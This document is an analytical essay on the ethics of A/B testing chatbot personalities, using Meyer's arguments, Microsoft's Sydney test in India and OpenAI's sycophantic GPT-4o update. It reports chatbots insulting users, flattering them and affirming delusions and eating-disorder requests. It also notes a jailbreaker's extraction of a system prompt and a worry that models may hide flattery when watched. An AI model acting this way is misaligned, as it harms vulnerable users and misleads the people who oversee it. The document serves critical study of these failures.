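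In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) showed 1,955 people two policies and a test comparing them, side by side. This let the researchers compare each person's rating of the test with their rating of the policy they liked less.

| Scenario | Less-liked policy (average, 1–5) | Test (average, 1–5) | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
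| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, participants rated the test lower than the less-liked policy. This answers the statistical objection and much of the complaint about the hospital, since every participant now knew that the director had two options. The results for genetic testing and retirement plans are the strongest evidence, because the critics' own reanalysis had found no dislike of experiments in those scenarios. Nearly a quarter of all participants objected to the test but to neither policy.

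But participants disagreed more than the average rating suggests. Across the scenarios, 44 percent ranked the test worst and 37 percent ranked it best. In the walk-in clinic scenario, where patients already got whichever drug the available doctor prescribed, most people ranked the test first even though its average rating was the lowest of the three. The scenario closest to AI, about the design of self-driving vehicles, was the only one where people rated the test above the policy they liked less, and Heck and colleagues could not explain why. None of the five scenarios involved a chatbot. Researchers still dispute how general the aversion is. In Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the management scholar Panagiotis Mitkidis says there would be a problem "if general experiment aversion really existed."

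The evidence suggests that a sizable minority of people dislike experiments in themselves, while many others dislike only what some experiments do. A company can't rely on public reaction to judge its conduct, because users may complain about a harmless test when they find out about it, and accept a harmful launch because they assumed someone had checked it.

### Testing a model's personality

Some choices between personalities fit Meyer's argument well. For example, a company may not know whether people learn more when a chatbot ends its explanations with a question or without one. Either version would be an acceptable default, and a test could show which works better. The argument fits less well when the company already suspects that one version is worse, measures the wrong thing, or doesn't assign users at random.

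#### A version that may be harmful

Medical researchers call it equipoise when the relevant experts, as a group, do not know which treatment is better for patients. Many treat equipoise as a requirement for random assignment, although its role is controversial. Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, applies a similar standard to companies, under which treating users differently at random is normally a problem of equality only if there is good reason beforehand to think that the versions differ significantly in their balance of risks and benefits.

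In the example with a million users, suppose that early evidence makes it 90 percent likely that B is the harmful version. Giving everyone A would now harm 1,000 people on average, while a half-and-half test would still harm about 5,000. Testing B on 1 percent of users would raise the average to only 1,080, which is a good reason to start small. However, the smaller test would be no fairer than the half-and-half test to the people given B, who would each still face a 0.9 percent risk of harm, nine times the risk to everyone else.

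Most tests of a new personality compare it with one that people already use, so the company usually knows more about the old version. It may still overestimate what it knows, since a familiar chatbot can also have unmeasured effects, such as making some people dependent on it. But if its own staff suspect that the new version flatters users, the company is no longer in equipoise about flattery and can't defend a test by saying it had no idea which version was better.

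People can disagree about whether the uncertainty is real. In one experiment, the dating site OkCupid reversed some of its algorithm's match ratings. Meyer argues that OkCupid gave nobody information it knew to be false, because it didn't know whether its algorithm could detect compatibility. The results gave it some reason for doubt, because although the algorithm did predict which pairs would exchange more messages, whether two people had been told they were a good match was a slightly better predictor.

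Her defense works for the claim that two people were compatible. But users presumably took the message as a report of the algorithm's rating, and that report was false. A company testing a flattering chatbot could be in a similar position. It might not know whether praise helps people finish their novels, but it would know that the model praises bad novels.

#### A test that measures revenue

Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars Entertainment, wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7 percent of the money people put in instead of 5 percent. He placed otherwise identical machines of both kinds on the casino floor. According to Meyer, people used them equally often and lost more on the 7 percent machines. Caesars then set all its slot machines to 7 percent, which brought in more than $300 million in profit over the next decade.

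Loveman ran a controlled test on an open question and acted on the result at the gamblers' expense. The law professor Ryan Calo raised this problem after the op-ed appeared, noting that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of people. Meyer answered that her argument doesn't cover such tests. She also thinks that if a 7 percent machine is ethical, learning by experiment that gamblers will tolerate it doesn't make it unethical.

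With a chatbot, it is harder to tell whose interests a measure serves. Meyer considers time spent on Facebook a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that people enjoy it, but she distinguishes what people want in the moment from what they want on reflection, as when someone trying to lose weight takes a second helping of dessert. A warmer personality could increase a chatbot's daily use either by helping people or by telling them what they like to hear. A company that relies on daily use to choose between versions could therefore give everyone the worse one, especially if it has no specific test for sycophancy, as OpenAI did not before April 2025.

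Meyer argues that a company must sometimes tell people the results of an experiment so they can decide whether to keep using the product. This applies when the company tested them without consent, exposed them to added risk, learned something important and decided to change nothing. OkCupid published its results on its blog.

#### A cohort that is not random

Suppose a company gives a new personality to free users and leaves subscribers on the old one. Free users then have no chance of keeping the old version, so the argument from equal chances does not apply to them. The company also learns less, because if free users complain more, the cause may be the new personality or a difference in what free users and subscribers ask for and expect.

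Volunteers and staff also differ from other users, but if they have agreed to receive changes first, a company can justify this by their consent rather than by the fairness of random assignment. Meyer suggests trying changes on customers who have opted in, then extending the promising ones to larger groups. She is more cautious about employees, because a customer can usually go to a competitor, while an employee with a career at stake may find it almost impossible to refuse.

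### Who belongs in the pool

Random assignment is not a wrong in itself when both versions are acceptable, nobody knows which is better, and the company will use the answer for its users' benefit. Any complaint a user has about being randomly assigned version B would also apply if the company had given B to everyone. But the company must first choose which group of people to randomize. Meyer acknowledges that even careful early trials leave this problem, because "someone has to go first."

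Her argument does offer one criterion for choosing them, since it covers tests whose subjects are drawn at random from the population that stands to gain from the results. A company that tested personalities only on free users and then offered the improved version only to businesses would fail this criterion. Drawing subjects from all users of the product would satisfy it.

But a pool of all users will include people for whom one of the versions is unacceptable. A restaurant could fairly toss a coin between the dairy dessert and the peanut dessert for customers who can eat both, but it would have to ask about allergies first. Similarly, a very agreeable chatbot may be harmless for most adults and dangerous for someone whose delusions it affirms. Meyer makes a related criticism of review boards, which have to assign each study a single balance of risk and benefit even though that balance can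 differ greatly between subjects.

Leaving vulnerable people out of a test protects them only while the test runs. If the company then launches the winning version to everyone, vulnerable users will receive a personality that nobody has tested on people like them. Meyer notes that in medicine, women and people with AIDS demanded to be included in research because they wanted access to its benefits.

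## Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in India: testing in one country before another

Meyer's defense of A/B tests works best when a company draws its subjects at random from everyone who stands to gain from the results. Many releases instead start in one country, so only its residents face the risk. Microsoft tested its search chatbot, code-named Sydney, this way. Some people in India were using it months before it launched in the United States, and at least two of them reported the hostile behavior that later made it notorious.

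### From the Indian test to the American launch

Microsoft says it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. The best-known report from the test came on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A user named Deepa Gupta wrote on the company's support forum that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had become rude after Gupta compared it with a humanoid robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen or care, and added "You are irrelevant and doomed," according to the transcript in Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). In another reply, which Willison (2023) quotes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the chatbot said "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

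Other users added to the thread. One said he had access to the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January, and posted a tirade from it that ended "You are human, and I am bot," as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Futurism described an exchange dated December 5 in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused them of spreading disinformation.

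Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, as a preview for people who joined a waiting list. Within days, users were posting their conversations with its chatbot. In the most famous one, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that very long chats could confuse the model and make it answer in a tone the company did not intend. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

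### What is documented and what is inferred

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft tested Sydney in India before the US launch | Microsoft confirmed it |
| Microsoft also tested it in Indonesia | Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the forum thread, thought so; Microsoft's statement names only India |
| The replies on the forum are genuine | No outlet could verify them, but the posts predate the US launch |
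| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 | Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it |
| Gupta was talking to GPT-4 | An inference from the date and the style of the replies |
| Indian and American users had the same version | No public evidence settles it |

The replies are probably genuine. Digital Trends, in *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*, found that nobody had edited the question or the answers since they were posted. Anyone faking them in November 2022 would have had to guess the chatbot's peculiar style, which most of the world first saw in February 2023.

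It is harder to say which model wrote them. When reporters asked about the thread, Microsoft called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models." That must be true of the test's first years, because OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August 2022. But Sydney was the feature's name, and Microsoft could change the model behind it. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time, as Platformer reported in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The company has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026.

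The chatbot that Microsoft launched in February also ran on GPT-4, so Gupta may well have used an early version of the model that later unsettled Roose. But nobody has published a record of which version Gupta used, and further training or a new system prompt could have changed the model's behavior in the eleven weeks before the launch. If the two versions were nearly the same, Gupta's complaint was direct evidence about the product Microsoft was about to launch. Even if they differed, the complaint was still a warning, because a fault that appears in two versions is unlikely to come from a quirk of either one.

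### Putting the risk on one country

Critics of Microsoft complain that it put the risk on users in India and that it did not act on what those users reported. A company could do either without the other. If Microsoft had tested Sydney on a random sample of Bing users worldwide and ignored their reports, only the second complaint would apply. If it had studied every complaint from India and fixed the chatbot before February, people could still ask why Indians had to find the faults.

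The first complaint is stronger here than for an ordinary staged rollout, because Microsoft had apparently skipped a safety check. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has written that the two companies used this process for GPT-4. But Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Indian test went ahead without the board's approval. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test had begun. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described that order of events in court, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

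OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of it informally. The researcher Jacob Hilton told the *New Yorker* that the episode was "kind of completely ignored." If even the directors did not know that GPT-4 was running in India, Indian users had little chance of knowing that the chatbot they were talking to ran on an unreleased model that had yet to pass its review.

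Americans who used the new Bing in February had at least signed up for a preview. Microsoft had already released the chatbot to users in India who had not volunteered, although a careful release usually starts with volunteers.

Microsoft's executives defended public testing in general. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his revealed things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab." According to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said a company has to "get it out and test it with people." They may be right that offline evaluation would have missed Sydney's hostility. That is a reason to test on the public, but it doesn't justify choosing India over Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. None of the published accounts gives the company's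 reason for choosing India.

### Ignoring what the users reported

Microsoft's own statements are part of the evidence that it missed the reports. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few complaints (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). One user had written on the forum that the bot should be removed or fixed completely, and the support agent answering the thread asked whether it was about Bing.

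The thread shows only that Microsoft had received complaints. Several headlines claimed that the company knew about the problem, but the people who decided on the launch may never have seen the complaints. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, though she thought they should have expected trouble from any chatbot. OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft before the US launch that the chatbot could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

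The secrecy of the test may help explain why the reports led to no action. People who don't know they are in a test have no special way to report problems, so they go to customer support, and support staff who don't know about the test can't tell whom to alert. An absence of complaints is then poor evidence that a chatbot is behaving well. Microsoft described people's use of the chatbot for "social entertainment" as something new it had learned from the February launch, although Gupta had been goading the chatbot about a robot in November.

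Gupta's complaint had been on the forum for twelve weeks when Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit. Complaints from American users and journalists prompted the limit within ten days of the launch. The contrast suggests that a company may learn less from a country whose users it can more easily overlook. It doesn't prove that Microsoft cared less about Indians, because there were far more American users and journalists, and a front-page story is harder to miss than a forum post.

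Ignoring the reports also undermines the best defense of testing on any group first, which is that its members take a risk so that the company can learn something. Testing in India first hardly benefited the Americans who waited, because the chatbot still behaved badly when it reached them.

### The rules for medical trials in poorer countries

Medical researchers have argued for decades about when a sponsor from a rich country may run a trial in a poor one. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that giving the drug zidovudine to women during pregnancy and birth, and then to their newborns, cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from about 25 percent to about 8 percent. Most poor countries could not afford the full course, so researchers tested shorter ones there, often against a placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in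 1997 that nobody would have allowed a placebo group in the United States. Defenders replied that the host countries needed to know whether a cheap course was better than no treatment, which was what most of their patients were getting.

The 2016 guidelines that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote with the World Health Organization contain two requirements, now widely accepted, for research in low-resource settings. The research must respond to the health needs or priorities of the people there, and its sponsors must make every effort to give those people access to any resulting product and knowledge. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki adds that researchers should include an especially vulnerable group only if they cannot do the research with a less vulnerable one, or if excluding the group would worsen its disadvantage.

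The Indian test does poorly on the standard of need. Microsoft could have used it to learn things that only Indian users could show, such as how the chatbot handled Hindi, Indian English or questions about Indian law. The company's own policy paper for India, *Governing AI* (2023), stresses deploying AI responsibly in "cultural and socioeconomic contexts that may be different than our own." But Microsoft has not described any question about India that the test was meant to answer, and it could have discovered in any country that the chatbot tended to insult people.

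The test comes closer to meeting the access requirement, since the new Bing was free and people in India could join the waiting list too. But this requirement constrains software companies much less than drug companies. A drug company may have to give up revenue or build a supply chain to provide a drug in the country where it ran the trial, while a chatbot company usually wants the extra users. The requirement would matter more if the company tested a model on free users in a poor country and then sold the finished version at a price few of them could pay.

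There are good reasons not to apply the medical rules in full. They exist largely because a sick person with no other source of care can't easily refuse a trial, but a Bing user who is insulted can switch to Google. Being called delusional by a chatbot is also much less harmful than an untreated infection. And India is not a low-resource setting in every respect. The CIOMS guidelines warn against applying that term to whole countries, and an Indian user who argues with a chatbot in English may be no poorer than the average Bing user in Ohio.

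Some bioethicists, among them Ezekiel Emanuel, also doubt that access to the tested product is the right requirement. They think a host community should receive a fair share of the benefits, of whatever kind, and decide for itself whether the arrangement is worthwhile. Some Indian users did benefit, because they tried an unusually capable chatbot before almost anyone else in the world. But they could not weigh that benefit against the risk, because Microsoft did not tell them what they were trying.

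The strongest case for borrowing from medicine is the Declaration of Helsinki's requirement that researchers have a reason to use one group when another would do. A chatbot company can easily meet this requirement because it already has users in many countries and can quickly choose among them.

### Good and bad reasons for choosing a country

A company may start in one country because of the language spoken there. This is a good reason if the new behavior depends on language or if staff can read complaints only in certain languages, since the first users should be able to make themselves understood. Choosing by language also favors countries where the company has many local employees.

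App makers often begin in New Zealand because starting in a small country limits how many people a bad change can reach. But a sample of the same size drawn from every country would limit the harm just as well. Some companies may also prefer a small or distant market because a failure there attracts less attention, which protects the company rather than its users. India is now too important a market to offer that protection, with about 180 million monthly users of ChatGPT, according to Madhyamam Online.

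Limited server capacity can justify releasing a change to only a few people at first, but it does not determine which people.

Law is the hardest reason to judge. A company may delay a release in one country because it has not finished a required safety assessment, which is what the law intends. But it may also start in a country because nobody there will ask for an assessment, using weak legal protection as a reason to expose that country's residents. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart, since in both the people with the strongest legal protection get the release last.

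Sometimes a company has to test a change on a whole country to see its effects. In 2017, Facebook moved posts by news outlets and other pages out of the main feed and into a separate one in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. A test on scattered individuals could not have shown how publishers would respond when their entire local audience had the new feed. But the test did so much damage because it reached that entire audience, and small news outlets reported losing much of their traffic overnight. Facebook ended it in March 2018. A chatbot mostly talks to one person at a time, so its maker can seldom give this reason for testing a new personality on a whole country.

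### Europe as the last to receive a change

In recent releases, the first country has often been a rich one, as the United States was for OpenAI's payment feature in November 2026. European users have repeatedly waited because of regulation, with mixed results.

Meta introduced its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. It postponed the European launch in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. The assistant reached the European Union in March 2025, at first only for text chats. Europeans went a year and a half without a free assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, a modest loss because they could use ChatGPT. In return, they got an assistant whose models, according to Meta, had not been trained on data from users in the EU.

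In April 2025, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. It initially left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, saying that local rules required additional reviews. Subscribers there got the feature in May, switched off by default. In the meantime, OpenAI had released and withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The company later acknowledged that memory could make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. European subscribers received the same flattering model but without the new kind of memory. They waited about a month longer for the feature and may have avoided some harm as a result, although the reviews were not about flattery.

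Waiting is less attractive when the change is meant to protect people. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18 so it could apply stricter limits to those accounts. It said the feature would reach the European Union some weeks later because of regional requirements. The delay spared European adults the early errors of a system that could mistake them for children, but it also left European teenagers without the added protection for longer.

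## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: from a small test group to everyone

Microsoft missed complaints about its chatbot from people in India. By contrast, the users who tried a new version of GPT-4o liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone in April 2025. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it for being sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

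OpenAI first released the change to a small group of users in an A/B test. These users approved of it, and OpenAI used their approval to overrule the employees who had noticed that something was wrong. Exposing the test group to the change would be easier to justify if it had alerted the company to the fault.

### How the update became sycophantic

To retrain a released model, OpenAI first trains it on ideal replies written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to many prompts, the company scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal matters most when the signals conflict, for example when a user won't like the correct reply.

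For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes favor replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company had tested several of the changes separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy.

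The system prompt may have contributed too. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. The earlier version instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

The danger of training on approval was known before the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a more accurate one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, told them not to be sycophantic.

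### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's review had four parts. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and replies on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks." Finally, the company ran a small A/B test.

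*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. People preferred the replies of one version, which came to be called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has not published how many people were in the test or how long it ran.

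The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member told the *Times* that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but they differ on how clear a warning the company had.

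OpenAI then had to decide whether to rely on good test results or a few employees' impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried it had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call."

The decision was understandable at the time. An expert's sense that a model feels off may only reflect taste, and a company that let any uneasy employee veto a release would release very little. But the objection concerned a particular behavior that OpenAI already discouraged and had not tested for. It could have quickly written a test, or at least checked a sample of HH's replies for flattery, without exposing any more users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

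### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update improved "both intelligence and personality." In its release note, OpenAI described "subtle changes" to the model's replies that would make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes, but gave users no warning of flattery.

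Complaints began right away. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new problems. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before subscribers did. The order made little difference, since The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman expected to finish with paying users later the same day.

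OpenAI released the update in stages, but these lasted about a day in total, which was too short for anyone to study the first group's reactions before the rest received it. OpenAI therefore learned from the public reaction what it should have learned from the A/B test, and exposed its whole user base in the process.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG anyway because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the comparison version in the A/B test, the test could have shown at most that HH was worse than a model that already flattered people.

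OpenAI published two explanations within days, but both addressed the general public. Georgetown Law asked how the company had informed the people who received the replies, which OpenAI now said had validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. Someone who made a decision based on such a reply that weekend might never have learned that the model was faulty.

### Harms from this update and harms from ChatGPT

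Not everything that went wrong with ChatGPT in 2025 should be attributed to HH. Most of the evidence about the four days comes from replies that people posted or described to journalists. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. When another claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a *Bloomberg* report in which a tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and the model wrote them.

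These examples show that the model would encourage dangerous behavior. But some came from people who were mocking or testing it, and they are not evidence of how many users acted on such replies. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the harm the update did.

The most serious cases come from a longer period, beginning before HH and continuing after it. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Other users spent weeks or months that spring and summer believing things the chatbot had told them, long after HH was gone.

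The cases are evidence about ChatGPT, and possibly about the flattering versions as a group, but not about HH in particular. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, the blogger varunprajan thinks HH probably did cause a suicide. The blogger reasons that if 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, even a 5 percent change caused by a new version would affect 28,000 people. But nobody knows whether HH changed that number. When OpenAI released HH, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

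### Why the test users' approval was misleading

Sycophancy tends to improve all the measures OpenAI used in its A/B tests. People who enjoy praise give flattering replies a thumbs-up, prefer them to blunter ones, and return to the chatbot. By these measures, a person whose delusions the chatbot affirms for six hours a day would rank among its most satisfied users.

The test was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. Good ratings could show that the training had worked, but not whether it had been a good idea. A measure not used in training, such as the accuracy of the model's comments on people's business plans, would have given the company more independent evidence.

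Choosing among several versions made this worse. Suppose a company tries five versions that are equally useful but flatter people to different degrees. If it picks the one with the highest approval and the most return visits, it will usually pick the most flattering. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes a similar argument about chatbots in general, observing that A/B tests usually favor whatever keeps people using a product.

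One flattering reply may be harmless, but months of them may distort someone's judgment. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test that compares single replies can't detect such a change, however many people take part.

Test users liked a model that many people later ridiculed, perhaps partly because users who complain in public are not typical. Flattery also works better on people who think they have earned it. Someone in a secret test who is told that an idea is brilliant can't know that everyone else is hearing the same thing. After the launch, people could compare screenshots. Goldman admits that the model's praise for her outlines felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea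 was second-rate.

OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that use caused the problems, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, a company should find out why daily use has risen before treating the rise as good news.

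### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, six months after the update, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often people in distress use ChatGPT. The figures, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), are shares of the users active in a given week. The last column converts them to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

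| Category | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to either | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | Conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

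OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs that someone may be attached to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Adding the three rows would overstate the total, because one person can appear in more than one category.

The estimates are based on signs in text, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. To find a useful share of the real cases, its system has to flag some people who are not in crisis. With a condition this rare, even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms. We also can't tell from the estimates whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition, since some people in any very large population will be in crisis in a given week.

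The figures may understate the risk because they count people who already show signs of an emergency, while flattery could also affect people who are vulnerable but currently well. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that those most at risk include people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population.

### How large a test would have to be

If OpenAI had been counting crises in April 2025, its ability to detect a harmful version would have depended heavily on the size of the test. The following example is illustrative, since nobody knows how many people tried HH or whether it raised the rate of crises.

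Suppose the company gives the new version to 1 percent of its 500 million weekly users, or 5 million people, for a week and compares them with 5 million who keep the old one. If 0.07 percent of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week, there should be about 3,500 such people in the group with the old version. If the new version raises the rate by a tenth, the company should find about 3,850 in the group with the new one.

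The counts would vary by chance even if the versions were identical. For rare events that happen independently, the standard deviation of a count, which measures its typical variation, is about the square root of the expected number. For the difference between two counts, it is the square root of their sum. So the gap between the groups, in standard deviations, is

(3,850 − 3,500) / √(3,850 + 3,500) ≈ 350 / 86 ≈ 4.1

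Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tests. With smaller groups, the result is much less clear.

| Users in each group | Old version | New version | Gap in standard deviations | Additional people in crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 35 | 38.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 500,000 | 350 | 385 | 1.3 | 35 |
| 5 million | 3,500 | 3,850 | 4.1 | 350 |

With 50,000 people in each group, chance would hide the effect. About one time in three, the harmful version would appear safer than the old one. The test would put only three or four more people in crisis, but the company would learn almost nothing from what happened to them. If it then released that version to everyone, another 35,000 people would be in crisis each week.

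By the usual statistical standard, a company that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent increase in the rate needs about 2.4 million people in each group. To detect a doubling, it needs only about 34,000. This is a good argument for expanding a test in steps. A small first group can rule out a large increase, and it makes sense to expose enough people to look for a smaller one only after that. Keeping the small group on the new version longer helps less than it might seem, because many of the same people will show signs of crisis from week to week.

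Real tests would be less sensitive than these numbers suggest. If half the flags are false alarms and the new version affects only the real cases, a 10 percent increase in crises raises the number of people flagged by only 5 percent. The gap in the largest test then falls from four standard deviations to about two.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report on two later models, explains that the company's online measurements of bad replies in sensitive conversations had "wide error bars" because such replies are very rare and its A/B tests are relatively small. OpenAI continues measuring after launch to get a more precise estimate, so in practice the general public supplies the evidence that the test group was too small to provide.

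Meyer's argument can justify testing on millions of people if the company has no reason to suspect harm and would otherwise launch to everyone. But if its own staff already think that a version flatters people, the company should fix the flattery before testing how many crises it causes. Flattery is also much easier to measure than crises, because it is common. A few thousand replies may be enough to show that one version praises bad ideas more often than another, although they won't show how the praise affects people.

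### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI made several promises in its two accounts of the episode. Readers can check some of them against its later release notes and system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models).

| Promise | Public record to autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Largely kept, though some tests came after a launch |
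| Let behavior problems block a launch | No published case of a blocked launch |
| Give more weight to expert testers | Outsiders can't tell |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates | No clear public example for a change in personality |
| Announce even subtle changes | Mostly kept, with gaps |
| Explain the known limitations of small updates | Seldom kept in the release notes |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept |

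The clearest improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new default model scored 0.052 for sycophancy in offline tests, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly as well as whether people liked the model, and it checked free and paying users separately.

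These figures warrant some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. If it judged the result with a similar score, the test again closely resembled the training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had told Goldman that a model trained not to flatter might learn only to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious."

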